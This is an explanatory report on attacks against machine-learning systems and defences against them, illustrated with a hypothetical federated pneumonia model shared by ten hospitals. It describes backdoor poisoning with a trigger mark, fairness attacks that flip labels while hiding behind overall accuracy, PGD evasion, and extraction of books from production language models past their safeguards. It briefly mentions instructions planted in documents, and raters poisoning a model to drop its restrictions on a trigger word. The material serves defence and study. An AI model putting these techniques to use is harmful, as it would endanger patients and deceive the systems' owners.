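# Defending AI systems against privacy, adversarial and fairness attacks

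## What are privacy, adversarial and fairness attacks, and where in a system's life do they strike?

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from data, so attackers can exploit them in ways that don't work on ordinary software. In a privacy attack, the attacker studies a system to find out about the people whose records it learned from. In an adversarial attack, the attacker changes the system's inputs, or the data it learns from, so that it gives wrong answers. In a fairness attack, the attacker tampers with the system so that it serves one group of people worse than others.

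Engineers have mostly built defences against these attacks one at a time, but a system in use faces all of them at once. A defence can also change the risk from attacks it wasn't designed to stop. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) survey these side effects in *SoK*. One example they give is that training a model to withstand manipulated inputs makes it easier for an outsider to tell which records the model learned from.

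### How a model learns

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input into an output. A classifier turns an input such as a chest X-ray into a probability for each of several labels, for instance "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Its training data are examples that come with the correct label. For each example the training program computes a loss, which measures how far the model's output lies from that label. The usual loss for classifiers is

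$$\ell(f(x), y) = -\log f(x)_y$$

where $f(x)_y$ is the probability that the model $f$ gives to the correct label $y$ for the input $x$. If the model puts a probability of 0.9 on the correct label, the loss is about 0.1. If it puts only 0.1 there, the loss is about 2.3.

The gradient gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Training takes a small step the other way, for one batch of examples $B$ after another:

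$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_{(x,y) \in B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

Attackers also use the loss and its gradients. Training lowers the loss on the training records in particular, so an unusually low loss on a record suggests that it was in the training data. An attacker can also take the gradient with respect to the input instead of the parameters to find the small change to an image that raises the loss fastest. The gradients that a hospital computes from its patients' scans contain some information about those scans.

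Large language models learn by the same procedure. The next piece of text serves as the label, so developers can train on enormous amounts of writing that nobody has labelled by hand. They then adjust the model using sample answers and people's ratings of its outputs.

### Ten hospitals

One hypothetical case serves as the example throughout. Ten hospitals want a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, but they may not share their images with each other. They therefore use federated learning. Each hospital computes updates from its own images and sends only those updates to a central server, which combines them into one shared model. After release, clinicians at all ten hospitals use the model to help read scans and correct it when they think it is wrong. Every month, the hospitals run another round of training on these corrections.

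### Three aims

The natural starting point for terminology is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It distinguishes predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, such as language models. For both, it lists three goals: to break a system's availability, to violate its integrity (make it produce the outputs the attacker wants) or to compromise privacy. For generative systems it adds a fourth, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on outputs.

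Privacy attacks come in two main forms. Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If the ten hospitals had trained their model only on patients in a study of a rare disease, knowing that a patient's record was in the training data would be enough to reveal their diagnosis. Data extraction recovers the records themselves. Vassilev and colleagues call this "data reconstruction" for predictive models and "training data extraction" for generative ones, but this report uses "data extraction" for both. They also count theft of the model's parameters as a privacy attack, though it harms the model's owner rather than the patients.

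Adversarial attacks are meant to make a model produce wrong outputs. In evasion, the attacker slightly changes an input, creating an adversarial example, but doesn't alter the model. Researchers have done this by putting black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misread them. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training data or training updates. This can create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when an input contains a chosen trigger but leaves it behaving normally otherwise. An attacker at one of the ten hospitals might add a small mark to the corner of some pneumonia scans and label them healthy. The trained model would then tend to classify any scan with that mark as healthy.

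A fairness attack usually works through poisoning too, but with a different aim. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) gives the attacker two goals, to widen the gap in outcomes between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group and to keep overall performance intact so that nobody notices. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tested this attack on a public set of 26,684 chest X-rays. For one group of patients at a time, chosen by sex, age or both, the researchers changed a share of the training labels from pneumonia to "no finding". The resulting models missed more pneumonia in the chosen group, while performance across all patients held up. A breakdown by group would expose the attack, provided that the test labels are sound and the group is large enough to measure. The paper calls the attack undetectable, which is true only for a hospital that looks just at overall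 figures.

The NIST taxonomy has no separate class for fairness attacks in its index of attacks, diagrams or glossary. Where Vassilev and colleagues discuss fairness, they mostly treat it as a property that may suffer when engineers optimise for accuracy or robustness. The nearest entry is subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts a model's predictions for everyone who shares certain features. If those features are age or sex, this is effectively a fairness attack. Other classifications do include fairness attacks. For example, the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) divides poisoning by its impact into attacks on performance, robustness and fairness. A separate class is useful because fairness attackers take care to preserve accuracy, so a defender who checks only for lost accuracy can miss them.

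### Bias without an attacker

Most unfairness in deployed systems arises without an attacker. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports, without separate disease labels. It matched or beat board-certified radiologists overall on several findings. Yet it wrongly cleared female, younger and Black patients more often than others, and its gaps between groups were wider than the radiologists'. On a Spanish dataset, the rate of missed cases differed between women and men by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and the largest difference was 24.1 points.

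Nobody had tampered with CheXzero, and Duddu and colleagues trace discriminatory behaviour of this kind to bias in the training data or the algorithm. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, points to mislabelled images, demographic imbalance and differences between the training data and the patients seen later. Yang and colleagues found that a simple classifier attached to the model's internal representation could predict a patient's race from the X-ray well above chance, whereas radiologists barely could. A model can therefore treat groups differently even without being given group labels.

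Group disparity is therefore the measured difference, whatever its cause, and a fairness attack is one possible cause. If the ten hospitals find that their model misses more pneumonia in young women, they can't determine from that measurement alone whether the cause is sabotage, a shortage of young women in the data, or both. Whether the disparity was deliberate still matters when choosing a defence, because an attacker can adapt to a correction.

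### Who can interfere, and when

Vassilev and colleagues divide a system's life into training and deployment. For tracking attackers a finer division works better.

During data collection, attacks can come from anyone who supplies records or labels. Some suppliers control both, while others control only the records. In malware detection, for instance, anyone may submit a file, but antivirus tools assign the label. The attack by Kulkarni and colleagues required access to the labels but not the images. In a hospital, a labelling contractor or a faulty automatic labeller could have that access. For language models, the suppliers include people across much of the internet. Publishers of large datasets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace what is there.

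During training, a participant can reduce accuracy, plant a backdoor or make the model less fair by sending the server a malicious update, without tampering with the training data. *Fairis* (2026), which proposes a defence for joint training, cites an attack by Kasyap and colleagues that raised disparity by 90 percent at its strongest setting. A server operator who sees each hospital's update separately can try to recover patient data from it, even while running the training as agreed. This attack falls outside the NIST taxonomy, whose privacy part covers only leaks from deployed models. Software suppliers can attack too, since whoever controls the training code can change the model's behaviour without altering any records.

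How a model is released determines how much later attackers know about it. If the hospitals publish the model's parameters, anyone can compute gradients and mount a white-box attack, one with full knowledge of the system. If they offer only a query service, outsiders are limited to black-box attacks, which rely on the model's answers. Attackers may also know what defence is in place, and an attack designed to get around it is called adaptive. Release can also spread backdoors, because many developers build on a model that someone else has trained and released, and researchers have found backdoors that survive further training by the new owner.

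Once the system is in use, ordinary users can query it for membership inference or data extraction, and anyone able to alter a scan before it reaches the model can attempt evasion. Evasion in practice is often cruder than in the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues report an analysis that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of gradient calculations. An attacker can also target a language model without being a user, by putting instructions in a document or web page that the model reads.

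Updating a model exposes it to poisoning again, this time by people who never had access to the original data. All three real cases of poisoning that Vassilev and colleagues describe exploited updates. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under 24 hours in 2016, spammers sent Gmail millions of emails to retrain its filter, and someone fed variants of a ransomware family to the malware service VirusTotal until it misclassified that family. In the hospital case, the clinicians who correct the model could poison it this way. Raters who give feedback on a language model could teach it to drop its restrictions whenever a certain word appears.

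### How to measure the damage

Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each one within a stated limit. For a model $f$ and an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$, of size at most $r$, that maximises the loss $\ell(f(x+\delta), y)$. The true maximum is usually impossible to find, so researchers report accuracy under the best attack they tried, and a better attack can only lower that figure. A certified defence instead comes with a proven minimum accuracy against every attack within the limit. Figures for different limits or different attacks are not comparable.

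The obvious measure of a membership inference attack, the share of correct answers when half of the tested records are members of the training set, is misleading. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows why by comparing two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1 percent of people with certainty and tosses a coin for the rest, while the other has a 50.05 percent chance of being right about any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first does anyone serious harm.

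This problem also occurs in real attacks. Carlini and colleagues tested the simplest one, which labels a record a member if its loss is below a threshold, on an image classifier. It was right 60 percent of the time overall, but only 48 percent of the time among the one percent of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable. They therefore recommend measuring the true-positive rate (the share of members correctly identified) with the threshold set to keep the false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly labeled as members) low, such as 0.1 percent. The simple attack scored zero on this measure.

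Their proposal has caught on, and *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) still rates it the most suitable number for comparing attacks. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that it ignores how rare members are. Suppose an attack finds 5 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it correctly flags 50 members and wrongly flags one non-member. With a million non-members instead, it still flags 50 members but also about 1,000 non-members, so being flagged reveals little about a patient. The measure is sound for ranking attacks, but the threat to a particular patient also depends on what the attacker knew beforehand.

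For group disparity, Chan and Tong use two standard measures. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ if the model flags a patient, $Y=1$ if the patient is really ill, and $S$ for the group, 0 or 1. Statistical parity difference compares how often the model flags each group:

$$\text{SPD} = |P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0)|$$

Equalized odds difference makes the comparison separately for the ill and the healthy, and takes the larger gap:

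$$\text{EOD} = \max_{y \in \{0,1\}} |P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, S=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, S=0)|$$

Some invented figures for the hospital model show how the two can part ways.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 250 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 225 | 150 |
| Healthy | 750 | 800 |
| Healthy but flagged | 75 | 40 |

The model flags 30 percent of men and 19 percent of women, so the statistical parity difference is 0.11. It catches 90 percent of ill men and 75 percent of ill women, a gap of 0.15, and raises false alarms for 10 percent of healthy men and 5 percent of healthy women, a gap of 0.05. The equalized odds difference is the larger of these two gaps, 0.15. Equalized odds is the better guide for diagnosis because a perfectly accurate model would have an equalized odds difference of zero, but its statistical parity difference would still be 0.05, since a larger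 share of the men are ill.

Both measures reach their maximum of 1 when group membership alone determines the predictions. Both are 0 for a model that flags nobody, so a low disparity means little unless we also know how many ill patients the model finds.

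## How can a model be kept from revealing its training data?

Models reveal training data because they memorise some of it. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman defined this for classifiers. A training procedure memorises a record's label if the model predicts that label after training on the full dataset $D$, but probably wouldn't after training on $D$ without that record. The degree of memorisation is the difference between the two probabilities:

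$$\text{mem}(x,y) = P[f_{D}(x)=y] - P[f_{D \setminus (x,y)}(x)=y]$$

An ordinary pneumonia scan scores near zero because thousands of similar scans teach the model the same thing, while a scan of a patient with a rare lung deformity may score near one.

Feldman argued that accurate learning may require memorizing some training examples. Real datasets tend to have a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that each occur only once or twice. If only one patient in the training data has a particular deformity, the model can only get the answer right for a second such patient by relying on the first. The training program can't distinguish a rare but correct label from a clerical error, so it fits both. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear whether the theoretical settings carry over to more typical datasets. If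 they do, any method that protects privacy will lose some accuracy on rare cases.

Language models also memorise text that appears many times in their training data. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) calls repetition one of the clearest predictors of memorisation. Rarity and repetition expose different records, and the two main privacy attacks differ in the same way.

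### Membership inference with reference models

Some records are easy for any model, so a low loss alone does not show that a record was in the training data. A clear scan of a healthy chest, for example, has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects for this by first measuring how hard each record is.

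The attacker gathers data similar to the target's and trains many reference models on random halves of it, so that half of these models have seen the record in question and half have not. Each reference model gives a probability $p$ for the record's correct label, which the attacker converts to a score $s = \log(p/(1-p))$. On this scale the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models that saw the record and another to the rest, then queries the target model and computes

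$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

A large ratio is evidence of membership. Suppose the hospital model gives two scans the same probability for the correct label, 0.95, which is a score of 2.94. For the unusual scan, reference models' scores average 3 if they trained on it and 0 if they didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The ratio is about 76, which is strong evidence of membership. For the easy scan, the averages are 3.2 and 3.0, and the ratio is just under 1, which is almost no evidence either way.

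On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the LiRA attack found 8.4 percent of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for the best earlier attack. LiRA needed 256 reference models, which is feasible for small classifiers.

Later work suggests that ordinary good practice removes much of this risk. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, repeated the attack on models better protected against overfitting, where a model fits its training data much more closely than new data. Their baseline CIFAR-10 model had a loss 71 times higher on new images than on training images, and LiRA identified 10.3 percent of its training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. With more varied training images and stronger regularisation (penalties and random disruptions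 that discourage close fitting), the loss ratio fell to 1.9 and LiRA identified 2.7 percent. When they instead adapted a model already trained on a large public image collection, LiRA identified 0.5 percent. These changes also raised accuracy, from 93.6 to 94.1 and then 97.0 percent.

Those are averages over all records, though, and don't guarantee protection for any one record. Jebreel and colleagues found that the set of records LiRA flagged changed a lot between training runs, while the ranking of records by exposure was more stable. This suggests that some records remain more exposed than others even in a well-trained model.

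### How well does membership inference work on language models?

Training hundreds of copies of a large language model is too expensive for almost anyone, so for years researchers tried attacks that needed less compute but did little better than guessing. It was unclear whether the attacks were weak or the models leaked little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, partly settled this question by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to one billion parameters and running LiRA on them. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the attack scores a random example from the training data above a random example from outside it, and is 0.5 for guessing.

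When models were trained with one pass over a typical amount of text for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. For a model with 140 million parameters, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. Longer texts and texts used late in training were more exposed.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of one document directly. The researchers re-ran the final 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They built 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair at random. The institute's released model was a near-perfect reference because it was trained on the same text in the same order, without the insertions.

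For documents that the model saw once, the AUC was 0.767, but the attack caught only 3.8 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. If two in every thousand candidate documents were members, more than 99 percent of the flagged ones would be false alarms. Attacks without a reference model performed close to chance. An attacker who set a separate threshold for each type of document caught 52 percent of members among short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

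The attack was more successful when documents were repeated in the training data. Among scientific papers, it detected 6 percent of those included once, 14 percent of those included twice, 41 percent of those included four times and 79 percent of those included eight times. These figures are rough, since each rests on about 100 pairs. Combining evidence from several documents also helped, and 13 matched pairs gave an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. A publisher can therefore check for its archive much more reliably than a person can check for one letter, provided that the publisher has comparable documents that it knows were not in the training data.

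### Extracting text

The standard extraction test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Success doesn't prove memorisation, because a good model can also guess predictable text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore compared training text with similar text written after the model's training data ended. On Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B completed 7.54 percent of training passages when it had to produce only 10 tokens. Their comparison put the rate for unseen passages at 1.84 percent, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was due to predictable text. When the model had to produce 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 percent for training passages and 0.04 percent for unseen ones.

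Averages like these hide heavy memorisation of popular works. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B by comparing each of four books with a later book by the same author. They found evidence of memorisation for 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost none for another novel, *Killer Instinct*. But an attacker can't always extract memorised text. Only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7 percent if small deviations count.

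In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models' safeguards against reciting training text (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They extracted the text from Gemini and Grok without trying to defeat the safeguards. The settings differed between systems, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most of the experiments on eleven in-copyright books yielded 10 percent or less. Memorisation also makes tests of ability unreliable. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI retracted the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified after finding that leading models reproduced its solutions almost verbatim.

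Hayes and colleagues found no link between how exposed a record is to membership inference and how easy it is to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest, 713 were in the training data, and the easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts. A slight statistical trace can reveal membership, but to recite a text, the model must assign a high probability to its exact wording at every step. A language model trained on hospital letters is therefore most likely to leak in full a letter that appears in many files. Other letters are not necessarily safe, because early attacks on language models recovered some rare and sensitive text, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) recounts.

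### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about a single record, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A training procedure $A$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ caps how much more likely one record can make any outcome. The basic definition of differential privacy, which *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) uses, has only $\varepsilon$. In practice, engineers also allow a tiny $\delta$, roughly the probability that the cap fails.

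The formula also limits membership inference, because a "yes" result from the attack is itself an outcome. The table below gives the limits for three budgets, leaving out $\delta$. The middle columns show how sure an attacker could become that a patient was in the data after starting out 50 percent or 1 percent sure.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Factor $e^\varepsilon$ | Certainty, starting from 50% | Certainty, starting from 1% | Most members caught at 0.1% false positives |
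|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% | 0.74% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% | 99.97% |

In theory, then, a privacy budget of 8 guarantees almost nothing. Yet *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, describes budgets up to 1 as strong and budgets up to 10 as reasonable, though it says the target of 10 is "currently undocumented but still widely used". The argument for these larger budgets is that real attacks succeed far less than the formal limits allow, because those limits hold even against someone who knows every other record and watches every step of training. That may well be true, but the argument then relies on how known attacks perform rather than on a proof.

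The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a patient has four scans in the data and the budget is 2 per scan, the patient's total budget is 8. Duplicate records add up in the same way. Related records can also weaken the guarantee, for instance when siblings with the same inherited disease are all in the data. The hospitals could instead count all of a patient's data as one record, which would require more noise for the same budget.

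Differential privacy deliberately does not protect facts about groups, since a model that learned nothing about groups would be useless. If the model learns that miners from a certain town often have scarred lungs, anyone who knows that a patient was a miner there learns something about that patient, even if the patient's scan was never in the data. Banaei and colleagues measured this kind of effect in a model trained on scientific papers. Similar papers outside the training data became more predictable, and this gain was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from training on a paper itself.

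Anyone who claims differential privacy should state $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the unit of privacy. NIST warns that a software vendor may promise that no one in a database can be re-identified. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance for judging such promises.

### DP-SGD step by step

DP-SGD changes the ordinary training step in two places, by limiting each record's gradient and by adding noise. One step goes as follows.

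1. The program draws a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of selection.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch, where ordinary training needs only the sum.
3. It shortens every gradient longer than a chosen limit $C$ to length $C$ and leaves the others alone. This is called clipping.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum.
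5. It divides by the expected batch size $b$ and updates the parameters.

With $g_i$ for the gradient of record $i$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{b}\left(\sum_{i \in B} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Suppose a batch has three scans with gradients of length 0.5, 1 and 4, and $C$ is 1. After clipping, the lengths are 0.5, 1 and 1. If all three gradients point the same way, the length of their sum falls from 5.5 to 2.5, and the third scan's share of it falls from 73 to 40 percent. More importantly, removing any one scan now changes the sum by at most 1. With $\sigma = 1$, an attacker trying to tell whether the third scan was in the batch has to detect a shift of 1 in noise with a standard deviation of 1.

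The noise also hides much of what the hospitals want the model to learn, since the whole sum is only 2.5. With 3,000 such scans, the sum could reach 2,500 while the noise stayed the same. Privacy therefore reduces accuracy less when batches are large, and models trained on small datasets lose the most. Clipping also reduces accuracy, and the loss can fall unevenly across groups. This is because long gradients tend to come from records that the model gets wrong, which are often the rare cases from which it has most to learn.

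Every training step uses some of the privacy budget, so the program has to track the total. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), which introduced DP-SGD, also introduced a tighter way to calculate it. For 100 passes over the data with a noise level of $\sigma = 4$ and one percent of the records in each batch, the older method gave a total of 9.34 and the new one gave 1.26. The noise was the same, so the lower figure came entirely from a better proof. After 400 passes the new method gave 2.55, so longer training weakens the guarantee, but slowly.

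The clipping limit, noise level, batch size and learning rate all affect one another, and *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes the results as highly sensitive to such settings. Finding good settings takes many trial runs, in addition to the extra computing that separate gradients and large batches require.

### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in 2025, was then the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, gives a privacy budget of at most 2, with a $\delta$ of about one in ten billion. This guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. Training required batches of about 518,000 sequences on average.

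The team compared it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores below are percentages on tests of school science (ARC-Easy), choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and factual knowledge (TriviaQA).

| | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
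| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The team estimates that VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of its gap to Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older data and training recipe of Gemma 2. Factual knowledge suffers most in relative terms, which fits Feldman's theory, since many facts appear in only a few places.

In return, the team found no memorisation. The standard extraction test, run on about a million training samples, produced no exact or near matches, whereas every ordinary Gemma model produced some. The formal guarantee is narrower than that result because it applies to each copy of a document separately, and some documents occur up to seven times in the training data. A passage that appears seven times has a privacy budget of 14, which caps the factor at about 1.2 million, too high to be useful. A long document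 split across several sequences loses protection in the same way.

An option that takes less compute is to start from an ordinary pretrained model and use DP-SGD only for the final training on private data. The VaultGemma team objects that this leaves all the original training data exposed. This matters less for the ten hospitals if the pretrained model learned from public images and their patients' scans are used only in the DP-SGD stage.

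### Weaker measures

Most developers don't use differential privacy throughout training and instead rely on measures without a proof of privacy. Removing duplicates probably gives the most protection for the effort. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, going from eight copies to one cut detection from 79 to 6 percent. Deduplication also fixes the weakness in VaultGemma's guarantee. Removing every duplicate is hard because copies differ in formatting and books quote one another. Cooper and colleagues found that a 2025 novel they had chosen as unseen text contained passages of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Deduplication also doesn't help the patient with the rare deformity, whose scan was already unique.

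Developers can limit what a model outputs. A hospital could return only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" instead of a probability, which stops LiRA in its standard form. But attackers can still learn from labels alone, for example by checking how the answer changes when they alter the scan slightly. Carlini and colleagues note that stronger attacks have broken many defences that lacked a proof. For language models, developers can block answers that match training text. A filter for exact matches misses passages with a few words changed, and the Harry Potter results show that the safeguards on commercial systems in 2025 were far from complete. These limits don't help once the parameters are public, since anyone can then run the model without them.

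Developers can also filter sensitive material out before training, as Google did with certain personal information for VaultGemma. This helps because a model can't recite a phone number that isn't in its training data, and removing one from a finished model is much harder. But filters catch only what they recognise, and they find names and numbers more easily than a description of an unusual illness that identifies the patient to anyone in the same village. Removing names from the hospitals' scans doesn't protect against membership inference, because an attacker who already has a copy of a patient's scan doesn't need the name.

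## How can a model be made to resist manipulated inputs?

In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for the change to an input, within a size limit, that most raises the model's loss. Researchers mostly use one of two limits. The $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to each pixel, for example at 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. The $\ell_2$ limit caps the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so an attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

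Tiny changes to an image can fool a model because they add up across many pixels. A greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000. Suppose changing any one of them by a single step moves the loss by 0.0001, up or down depending on the direction. Random changes to all the pixels would mostly cancel out and move the loss by about 0.02. If every change goes in the direction that raises the loss, the loss rises by about 5, which lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to below 0.01. Real models aren't this simple, but the same effect occurs in them.

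The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the attacker those directions. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and $\Pi$ brings back any pixel that has gone past the limit.

Keeping a model's parameters secret doesn't prevent adversarial attacks. An attacker can estimate the gradient from the model's answers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also build the adversarial example on a similar model and try it on the target. Cruder attacks can be numerous. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some of them with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

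### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking the model throughout its training, so that it learns to give the right answer anyway. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

The maximum is the evasion attack, and the developer takes the minimum to find parameters $\theta$ for which even the worst changes do little damage on average. One round of training goes as follows.

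1. The program draws a batch of $N$ images with their correct labels.
2. It holds the parameters fixed and runs a PGD search on each image, which gives a change $\delta_i^*$ that raises the loss.
3. It computes the loss on the altered images, using the original labels. A scan that shows pneumonia keeps the label "pneumonia" however the search has altered it.
4. It updates the parameters to lower that loss:

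$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i^*), y_i)$$

Each update changes which alterations work, so the next round needs a new search. With ten search steps, a round takes about eleven times as much computation as a round of ordinary training.

The method depends on the search coming close to the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. It ended in many different places, but the losses there were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would find a much higher loss. A search that uses less computation can fail, though. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) recounts that models trained against a single large gradient step were weak against PGD.

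In 2017, the best CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues classified 46 percent of images correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives more recent figures for all 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entries date from 2024. The table shows the most robust model for each set of photographs, with accuracy in percent. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories and ImageNet has 1,000.

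| | Limit per pixel | Robust model, ordinary images | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 |

The last column overstates how much accuracy a model loses when it is made robust, because the best ordinary models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design, the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. If the ten hospitals lost that much accuracy, they would get 85 more of every 1,000 untouched scans wrong, in addition to any loss of privacy or fairness. That is a lot of extra errors to accept unless they have reason to expect evasion.

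The models' scores under attack come from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. A weaker attack would make the models look more robust than they are. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one robust ImageNet model scored 48.4 percent under a 100-step PGD search but 42.4 percent under AutoAttack.

Bigger models and more training data help, but probably only up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reviews work that found the gains on CIFAR-10 level off near 90 percent, partly because some of the altered images fool people too. The figures also cover only changes within the stated limit. Rotating an image slightly or shifting its colours can change nearly every pixel by more than 8 steps, and ordinary classifiers often fail on such images.

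### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training can't prove that a better attack will fail, but randomized smoothing can, for changes within a stated distance of each input. The system makes many copies of a scan, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, no change to the original scan within that distance can alter the answer.

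Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how small. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the share of noisy copies that get the top label and $p_B$ the share that get the runner-up. The answer can't change within an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

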